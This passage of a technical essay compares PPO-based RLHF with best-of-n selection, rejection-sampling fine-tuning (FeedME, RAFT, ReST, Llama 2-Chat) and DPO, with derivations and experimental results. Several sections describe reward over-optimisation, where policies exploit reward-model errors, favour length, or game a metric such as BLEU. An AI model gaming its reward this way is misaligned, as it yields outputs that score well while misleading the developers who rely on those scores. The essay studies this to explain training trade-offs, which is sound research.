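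WebGPT also provides evidence on whether a model can outperform its human demonstrators, which InstructGPT's evaluation could not show. People preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons. The WebGPT team took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since imitation alone should not exceed 50%, though they acknowledged that an imitating model could do so by making fewer random mistakes than the demonstrators. If they are right, preference data took the model past its demonstrators without any reinforcement learning.

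The reward model's scores also greatly overstate how often people prefer the selected answer. By the $n/(n+1)$ rule, the reward model should score a best-of-64 answer above an ordinary one about 98% of the time, but people preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time. Some of that gap would remain even with a perfect reward model, because people disagree with one another about which answer is better. The rest comes from high scores that did not correspond to better answers.

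Nakano and colleagues suggest that the combination did no better than selection alone because both methods were exploiting the same reward model and because PPO makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves selection less to choose from. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured this loss of variety in a coding model trained with GRPO, a later reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward based on the share of software tests a program passed. Training raised the chance of solving a programming contest problem in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the chance of solving it in at least one of 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. They then changed the objective to reward the best of several attempts, as the WebGPT team had suggested, and gained up to 3.7 percentage points over their baselines on that measure. Reinforcement learning can therefore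 work well with selection if the training takes selection into account, which PPO in WebGPT did not.

### PPO and selection against the same reward model

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two methods in InstructGPT's own setting, with the same kind of prompts and demonstrations and no browser. Measuring over-optimisation precisely would have required a very large number of human judgements, so the paper used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of a response.

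The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then used PPO or best-of-*n* to raise the proxy's score, usually with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and measured how the gold score changed.

Under both methods the gold score rose and later fell. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

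$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d=\alpha_{\text{bon}}/(2\beta_{\text{bon}})$ and loses all its gain by twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

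PPO used far more KL than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-*n* searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows roughly as $\log n$, while each PPO step modifies the policy produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The higher KL does not make PPO's answers worse, because a policy can change its wording in ways that increase KL but leave quality the same. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised.

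The methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. That higher peak is the best evidence for PPO in these experiments, because it suggests that reinforcement learning can get more out of a given reward model than selection can. But the gold score came from another reward model, closely related to the proxies, which may have shared some of their mistakes. The team warns that correlations between reward models could keep the results from transferring to human judgements. AlpacaFarm, and Kirk and colleagues, later compared PPO and best-of-*n* more directly.

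Under either method, larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. This fits the view that the reward model accounted for most of the improvement.

The team also tested the KL penalty, which it had turned off in its other PPO runs. A larger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. This could explain why contractors disliked InstructGPT models trained with no penalty, if those runs had continued past their peak. The team cautions that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

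### When more samples make answers worse

A reward model is trained on ordinary responses but then used to select extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, even past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

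Whether this happens depends on which responses receive the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions with right and wrong answers and treats selection as a competition between the top scores of each group. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. About 62% of the answers scoring above 1 are correct, but only about 6% of those scoring above 4 are. Choosing the higher-scoring of two samples would improve accuracy, but choosing the highest-scoring of thousands would make it much worse than picking an answer at random.

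Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this decline is a general risk with an imperfect reward model and can begin once *n* passes a critical value. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they found that accuracy first rose with *n* and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

They also worked out a limit on what any method can achieve with a given reward model. It depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the starting policy already gives to good responses. For a better policy $\pi^*$, they define

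$$C=E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. If $\pi^*$ always gives one excellent answer that the starting policy writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. In the worst case, any method falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. With $C=100$ and a typical error of 0.02, the shortfall is 0.05, even with unlimited computing.

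The theorem covers methods that sample from a fixed model, but the same reasoning seems to apply to PPO, which also gets information about quality only from the reward model. A better algorithm cannot recover human preferences that the reward model failed to learn.

Huang and colleagues proved that, even with the best choice of *n*, best-of-*n* reaches this limit only under a strict form of coverage. They also proposed a more cautious selection rule whose performance does not fall as *n* grows. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, however, Sriraman and Block (2026) showed that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal if success is measured by win rate instead of average true reward, and the reward model's error by how often it gets a pairwise comparison wrong.

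These terms are also the best match for InstructGPT, whose reward model learned from pairwise comparisons and whose main results were win rates. Sriraman and Block also note that in the earlier paper's experiments, a well-tuned best-of-*n* mostly did better than the cautious rule, or did as well with fewer samples. But they agree that too many samples still lead to over-optimisation, and they propose a variant to prevent it.

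A system can also choose at random among the *n* responses, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance, instead of always taking the top one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that this reduces over-optimisation, especially with a poor reward model. The chosen responses score somewhat lower on average, but the choice depends less on the reward model's most extreme scores.

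PPO's KL penalty has a similar purpose and can also fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are relatively common, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows real quality to keep increasing. Over-optimisation is therefore no general reason to prefer PPO to selection, since with either method a developer needs an independent check on quality to decide when to stop.

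### How much the preference data can support

If the reward model is the bottleneck, the amount of preference data behind it should limit the gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a limit in September 2026. In their model, the improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, the distance the policy may move from where it started. While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, moving further helps. Beyond that point the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and further optimisation risks making the answers worse. The returns from data are small too. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%.

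To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by it. For each proxy, they recorded the best gold score that selection could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. The data for that proxy therefore clearly support slow growth but don't determine its exact form. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$.

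Aouad and colleagues got nearly the same fit when they replaced selection with exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score. In theory, tilting gives the best possible policy for an objective with a KL penalty, the kind that InstructGPT was trained on with PPO. The similar fit suggests that gains depend on data in much the same way under selection as under an ideal reinforcement learner. It does not show that PPO would behave the same way, because the tilted policy only reweighted 8,192 responses that the starting model had written. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

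### The price of every answer

Even if selection matches PPO in quality, the compute it needs for each request is a serious obstacle for a product. InstructGPT's PPO stage generated about 256,000 responses in total. A best-of-64 system generates that many after answering 4,000 requests, and it must generate another 64 for each new request. PPO training also uses compute for other steps, but a developer only has to train the model once. The system can generate the samples in parallel, but the user still has to wait until the reward model has scored them all.

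The gains also shrink quickly. In the normal example, choosing the best of four samples raises the average score by 1.03 standard deviations, but going from 16 samples to 64 adds only 0.58. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate amount of selection was generally efficient for a fixed amount of computing per answer. Their efficient combinations were 4 samples from the 760-million-parameter model, 16 from the 13-billion model and 64 from the 175-billion model. They also found that PPO gave some benefit when computing per answer was more limited.

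That was a practical reason for OpenAI to train its model instead of selecting among samples for every customer, but PPO is only one way to train a model using the reward model's judgements. A developer could also run best-of-*n* once on a large set of prompts and train the model to imitate the selected samples.

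## Training on selected samples: FeedME, RAFT, ReST and Llama 2

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on the responses chosen by best-of-*n* selection. The developer generates the extra samples once, during training, and the deployed model then generates only one response per request. OpenAI had been selling models trained in much this way since early 2022 under the name InstructGPT, and many people assumed that PPO had produced them.

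### The models OpenAI sold

In January 2022, OpenAI described RLHF as its "core technique" for training InstructGPT. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the footnote, which mentioned a slightly different method and promised details in a later publication. Researchers therefore took the behaviour of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model available to customers for most of that year, as evidence of what RLHF does. The title of one post on the forum LessWrong, for instance, blamed RLHF for the model's tendency to give the same few answers. In November its author removed that claim from the title and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several people said that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model.

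A commenter on the correction soon pointed to an index of models that OpenAI had just released. OpenAI later took the index down, but *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, a Chinese-language copy, preserves its list of training methods.

| Method | What OpenAI trained on | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Human demonstrations | davinci-instruct-beta |
| FeedME | Human demonstrations, and model samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality | text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 |
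| PPO | Scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons | text-davinci-003 |

FeedME is short for "feedback made easy". OpenAI said it distilled the best responses from all of its models, which means it trained a model on the outputs of others. Human labellers selected the responses, so on this description the method needs neither PPO nor a reward model. Until text-davinci-003 came out in late November, the main InstructGPT models on sale had learned only by imitation.

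How strongly FeedME counts against the need for PPO depends on which models wrote the top-rated samples. Jan Leike, one of InstructGPT's authors, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few, if any, from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. OpenAI had PPO-trained models by then, since some of them wrote responses for InstructGPT's reward model data. If they also wrote many of the samples rated 7 out of 7, FeedME was partly copying the results of PPO. FeedME shows that a company could sell a useful assistant whose own training involved no PPO, but it doesn't show that the company could have built it without using PPO at any stage.

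The release of text-davinci-003 gave outsiders a rough comparison of the two methods. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested 003 against 002 on several tasks, including labeling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, 003 got 87.2% right and 002 got 91.6%. Without examples, 003 scored more than 30% higher than 002 and roughly matched 002's score with examples. 003 could also write rhyming verse, which 002 mostly could not. When asked for a one-sentence summary, 003 used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for 002.

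We would expect this pattern if PPO made a model better at following a bare request. But the two models differed in other ways. OpenAI warned in its index that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so even models trained by the same method might have seen different data. *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a Microsoft support thread, quotes the index as describing 003 as an improvement on 002. That wording does not show whether OpenAI ran PPO on top of FeedME or in place of it. Scale AI was also not a neutral judge, because it had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for 003.

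Some developers who regularly used both models thought the larger improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. That comparison is also confounded, because 002 was built on a newer base model trained on both text and code. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run a better test, because OpenAI told developers to move off all three text-davinci models by January 4, 2024.

### Selection as a policy gradient

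After the index appeared, forum readers argued about whether FeedME was a form of reinforcement learning. Some said it was, because it involves rating a model's samples and training on the best ones. Others said it was still imitation, because the method doesn't identify which steps of a response earned the rating. The algebra partly supports both views.

Suppose the current policy $\pi_\theta$ writes $N$ responses, with $y_i$ answering prompt $x_i$, and a grader keeps $M$ of them. Let $F_i$ be 1 for a response the grader keeps and 0 for one it discards. Fine-tuning raises the average log probability of the kept responses, so it moves the parameters in the direction

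$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{N}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The two sides are equal because the zeros remove the discarded responses from the sum on the right. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient for fine-tuning on selected samples is the policy gradient with the advantage $\hat A_t$ replaced at every token by $F_i$, which is 0 or 1. The two gradients otherwise differ only by constants that change the size of the step and not its direction.

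Bad responses with a weight of 0 still become less likely on the whole, because training makes the kept responses more likely. The gradient of the log probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so subtracting the same number from every weight leaves the average direction unchanged. If the grader keeps a quarter of the responses, weights of 0.75 and −0.25 push the policy the same way on average as weights of 1 and 0. The subtraction reduces the noise in the estimate, which is partly what PPO's value function is used for.

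The imitation gradient matches the policy gradient only for the first step after sampling. After that, PPO's clip begins to limit how far the policy moves, while imitation has no such limit. If imitation continued to a perfect fit, the result would be the old policy restricted to the responses the grader kept. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) derive a similar expression for their method, which keeps the original human examples in the training set. Those examples add a second term to the gradient, which they argue stops the policy from drifting too far from human text. This term partly fills the role of InstructGPT's KL penalty.

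When the grader keeps the best of $K$ samples for each prompt, a response that outscores a share $u$ of the policy's responses is kept with probability $u^{K-1}$, which is its average weight. With $K=32$, a response at the 99th percentile has an average weight of 0.73, one at the 90th percentile has 0.04, and a typical response has almost none. Only the order of the scores matters, so the best response gets the same weight however small its lead.

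Discarding the size of the score can do harm, as the Han Solo example shows. Using the same invented scores (1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", −3 for an error), suppose a model that hasn't learned about the film guesses 90% of the time, with one guess in ten correct, and abstains 10% of the time. If the developer keeps every response that scores 0 or more, the training set contains the abstentions (10% of all responses) and the lucky guesses (9%), and a model that imitated it perfectly would abstain 53% of the time. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, only the lucky guesses remain, and the model would learn never to abstain. Weighting the responses by their full scores would discourage guessing, because a guess scores −2.6 on average. Selection can therefore teach a model to admit ignorance, depending on where the developer sets the threshold.

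With a practical number of samples, best-of-*n* can move a policy only a few nats from the SFT model. Repeating the selection and training removes this limit. If a model learned to imitate its best-of-32 responses perfectly, each sample in the next round would already be the best of 32, and the best of 32 of those would be the best of 1,024. Ten such rounds would equal choosing the best of about $10^{15}$ samples, a KL divergence of about 34 nats. No real model imitates that well, but the calculation shows how repeated selection could reach responses that the SFT model almost never writes. Repeated selection also gives the policy much more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

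These methods therefore train the model on graded samples without PPO's clip, value function or token-by-token credit. If they match PPO, that undermines the claim that PPO itself was essential. The claim that online reinforcement learning was essential is harder to refute this way, because some of these methods are partly online. Selecting once from a fixed set of samples involves no online learning, but repeatedly drawing new samples from the improved model retains much of it.

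### RAFT

The first prominent test against PPO came in April 2023, when Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed "reward ranked fine-tuning". Each round of RAFT has three steps:

1. The current model writes $K$ responses to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt goes into a training set.
3. The model trains on this set for two passes, and the next round begins with the new model.

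The rounds continue until the reward stops rising, which took 10 to 12 rounds with $K=32$. Such a run generates around 700,000 responses and trains the model on about 22,000 of them. InstructGPT's PPO stage generated roughly 256,000 responses and trained the model on all of them.

The team followed InstructGPT's stages on a smaller scale. It started with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 112,000 response pairs in which people had marked the response they found more helpful or harmless. It trained the SFT model to imitate the preferred responses and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs. RAFT and PPO started from the same SFT model and used the same reward model, a control that the InstructGPT paper lacked. The table gives average scores on 4,608 test prompts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case the preferred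 responses, so lower is better.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, *K* = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, *K* = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

The preferred responses in the dataset scored 1.873, so by the reward model's measure, both methods produced better responses than the text the model had learned to imitate. RAFT with 32 samples beat both PPO runs on reward and perplexity. With 8 samples, its reward was slightly lower than the better PPO run's. PPO's perplexity also grew faster as its reward rose, while RAFT's stayed nearly constant even without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty to RAFT kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered its reward and did not improve perplexity.

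Seven people then compared responses to 100 of the test prompts without knowing which model had produced each response. They preferred RAFT to PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 in 66 cases and PPO in 14, with 20 ties. When the PPO coefficient was 0.05, they preferred RAFT in 44 cases and PPO in 32, with 24 ties. If RAFT and this second PPO model were equally good, a gap at least that wide among the 76 untied cases would occur by chance about one time in five. With GPT-4 as the judge, RAFT won 65 to 32 against the first PPO model and 69 to 28 against the second, with 3 ties in each comparison.

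Halving one coefficient in PPO was thus enough to reduce a large gap in the human judgements to nearly a draw, and more tuning might have changed the result further. Dong and colleagues tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates, and otherwise mostly kept the default settings of TRL, a public software package. A more serious problem is that they trained PPO with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, whereas RAFT updated all 7 billion parameters. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of full training. The reward scores also come from the same reward model that both methods were trained to optimise, so they show only which method optimised it more. The human judgements avoid that problem but cover only 100 prompts. They may also reflect length, because RAFT's responses were about a fifth longer than those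 of the first PPO model.

The team used LoRA for PPO because full PPO training did not fit on its eight GPUs, which had 48 gigabytes of memory each. PPO has to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value function. RAFT loads one model at a time. It finished in 5 to 7 hours, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours.

The memory saved could also go toward a better reward model. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model that predicted human choices with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the smaller one, but could not fit it into PPO training. If the reward model limits how good the final policy can be, selection with the larger reward model may beat PPO with the smaller one. The team did not test this and used the smaller reward model for both methods. Still, it is a practical argument for selection, and it would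 hold even if PPO proved somewhat better with the same reward model.

RAFT can also train a model on another model's samples. The reward of GPT-Neo-2.7B rose from −1.23 to 0.739 when it was trained on selected responses from LLaMA-7B, a stronger model, but only to 0.210 when it was trained on its own selected responses. Learning from other models may also have helped FeedME, which used the best responses from many OpenAI models.

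RRHF, which Yuan and colleagues published the same month, goes further in this direction. According to Dong and colleagues, RRHF collects responses from diverse sources and fine-tunes on those with high rewards, while RAFT concentrates on fresh samples from the model being trained. Later studies used RAFT as a baseline, some for reasoning tasks.

### ReST

In RAFT, every batch of samples serves for one round of training. Gulcehre and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to get more out of each batch. Their method, ReST, alternates between two steps:

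- **Grow.** The current policy writes many outputs for each input, and a reward model scores them. The original human examples stay in the dataset.
- **Improve.** The developer discards every output that scores below a threshold and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. The developer then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again, at a lower learning rate.

In ReST, several Improve steps follow each Grow step, training the policy on progressively smaller, higher-reward subsets of the same samples. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the thresholds rose from 0.7 to as high as 0.99. The ReST paper describes RAFT as a special case with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold that keeps the same share of samples each time.

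The team tested ReST on German-to-English, Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese translation. The reward model was Metric X, an existing model that predicts how good a translation is, given the source text. Each additional Improve step raised the reward on all three datasets. The team also tried replacing imitation with several more elaborate losses from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. After one round, imitation gave the highest reward.

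The team also ran PPO on the German data. The supervised model's average reward was 70.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. PPO reached 71.6, while ReST reached 77.8 with one Grow step and four Improve steps, and 83.1 after a second Grow step. PPO and the first ReST run had access to a similar amount of data. PPO's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, also fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues took the drop as a sign that PPO was exploiting the reward model.

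A method that exploits its reward model should earn a high reward, but this PPO run gained less than one point, so it looks more like a run that went badly than a fair sample of what PPO can do. The same team noticed that PPO quickly learned to exploit BLEU or a similar metric when that metric was the reward, so it could optimise strongly on translation. The comparison shows that ReST was easier to get working, which is of some use to a developer, but it is much weaker evidence about which method is better when both work.

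The human ratings don't help here, because raters compared ReST only with the supervised model. They scored translations from 0 to 6, and every version of ReST did significantly better than that baseline. But the versions with the highest reward were not the ones raters liked best. A second Grow step increased the reward further, while raters still favoured a single step. Selection therefore ran into over-optimisation, as PPO does. One version that raters scored well used a loss with a learned value function and a KL penalty, which Gulcehre and colleagues credit with preventing it from overfitting the reward model. Some of the components that selection can drop may therefore have been worth keeping.

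ReST reduced the sampling that best-of-*n* requires for each request. The best ReST model needed fewer than 10 samples per input to match the reward that the supervised model reached with 200. Most of the search now happened once, during training, instead of at every request.

How much of this applies to an assistant is debatable. In translation, the source sentence fixes most of what a good output must contain, and the supervised model has usually learned from many human translations. Good outputs are therefore common among its samples, so selection works well. A request for a business plan or a poem leaves far more open. Researchers have also tested translation reward models against human ratings for years, and reference translations provide an independent check. The team could see the PPO run going wrong because BLEU fell. InstructGPT's developers built their own reward model and had to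 go back to paid contractors to check whether higher scores meant better outputs.

The mechanics of ReST do carry over, since it needs only a model that can write samples and another that can grade them, but the size of its advantage over PPO is unlikely to carry over. Online reinforcement learning also remained in use for translation after ReST. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a system for 1,600 languages, applied GRPO after supervised fine-tuning to improve translations further, with a reward based on overlap with references. In coding, *ReST-RL* (2025) combined selection with online reinforcement learning. It uses rewards to select promising beginnings of answers, has the model write new endings, and trains on those endings with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. This method did better than GRPO alone.

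### Llama 2

The most important use of selection in 2023 was in Llama 2-Chat, an assistant that Meta released openly in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Meta worked on a scale closer to OpenAI's than to the RAFT team's. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that the resulting model's outputs were often as good as what its annotators wrote by hand. It then spent its annotation budget on more than 1.4 million comparisons, which it used to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

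Annotators delivered the comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained successive models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It sampled several responses to each prompt from the latest model, kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the kept responses. Each of these versions appears to have involved a single round of sampling and training. After V4, Meta ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

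Meta noticed that V3 had become worse at composing rhyming lines, a side effect of selection. Until then, each version had trained only on samples from the one before it, so a model could lose an ability that few of the selected responses used. Meta began mixing in the best samples from all earlier versions and says that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta had applied PPO. Those reward models may well have favoured a model trained to score highly on them, so Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. This reduced the advantage, but the final version, which included PPO, still won more than 60% of comparisons. The margin was narrower still with human evaluators. On about 4,000 prompts, none of which involved coding or reasoning, they preferred the 70-billion-parameter model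 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called it a tie 31.5% of the time.

These figures come from different judges, so subtracting one from another does not show what PPO added. Comparing successive versions is not much better, because each had new preference data, more prompts and a more accurate reward model. Meta itself credits the growing body of preference data for its ability to train better versions. Meta's well-resourced team trained a leading assistant mostly through selection, but still thought PPO worth adding at the end.

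Adding PPO to Llama 2's training did not take much compute by Meta's standards. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, with the same clip setting of 0.2 that OpenAI had used. At about 330 seconds per iteration, this took between 18 and 37 hours for the largest model. The PPO stage used at most about 205,000 responses, fewer than InstructGPT's.

Meta said the methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling samples many responses to each prompt from the same policy. PPO samples one response per prompt but updates the policy after each batch, so later responses come from a policy already trained on earlier ones. Meta added that repeated rounds of rejection sampling make this difference less pronounced, which agrees with the algebra above.

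Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter review of the release, highlighted the order of the two methods and quoted Meta's claim that reinforcement learning is fundamentally responsible for the superior writing of language models. That is best read as a claim about training on graded samples rather than an endorsement of PPO, because Meta classed rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning algorithm too and used it alone for the first four versions.

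Meta used only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model to generate samples for selection. It fine-tuned the smaller models on the large model's selected responses, much as Dong and colleagues had trained GPT-Neo on LLaMA's. For the smaller models, rejection sampling was therefore also distillation, so their quality partly reflects the ability of a much larger model. Meta left that effect to future work.

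## The view that preference data suffice without reinforcement learning: DPO

RAFT, ReST and the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat did without PPO, but each used a reward model to choose samples for training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither PPO nor a separate reward model. It trains the policy on ranked pairs of responses with an ordinary classification loss, without generating new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced the method and reported that it matched or beat PPO on three tasks. If that result extends to general assistants, the gains from InstructGPT's last two stages came from the rankings, and OpenAI could have used those rankings in a much simpler way.

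### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the objective of InstructGPT's PPO stage, without the pretraining term and with a more general name for the frozen SFT model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

PPO searches for the best policy by trial and error, but algebra gives it directly. Define

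$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then renormalized.

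In an invented example with $\beta=0.1$, the reference model writes only two responses, A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%. A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 0.2. The factors are $e^0=1$ and $e^2\approx7.39$, and $Z$ is about 1.64, so the best policy writes A 55% of the time and B 45%.

Earlier researchers knew this formula but had little practical use for it, because nobody can sum over every possible response to a real prompt. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

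$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. OpenAI's reward model loss uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. In the example, the remaining term is 0.151 for B and −0.049 for A. The difference, 0.2, is the true gap in reward.

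The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the choices people made. Write $h_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ for the log ratio of the chosen response, and $h_l$ for that of the rejected one. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-E\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_w-h_l)\big)\right]$$

This is OpenAI's reward model loss with $\beta$ times a log ratio in place of the score. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and fitting that reward model also trains the policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that this form can express, and the two differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt.

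### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to generate the chosen response, and about one-twentieth as likely to generate the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The implied probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, both log ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69.

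Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in this example. At a margin of 5 it is below 0.01, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. Rafailov and colleagues also tried "unlikelihood" training, which pushes the two responses apart without this weighting. On summarisation, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

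The table compares DPO with the stage it replaces.

| | InstructGPT's PPO stage | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | SFT model | SFT model |
| Human preference data | Through the reward model | Directly |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Responses sampled during training | About 256,000 | None |
| Value function | Yes | No |
| Tie to the starting model | KL penalty on the policy's own responses | Log ratios on the responses in the dataset |
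| Prompts without rankings | 31,144 | Cannot use them |

DPO therefore tests three of the four claims at once. It cannot test the claim about preference data because it requires such data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this dependence DPO's main downside, since policy gradient methods can learn from any reward, including an automatic check of an answer.

### The original experiments

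The three tasks were continuing film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering a single message from a user.

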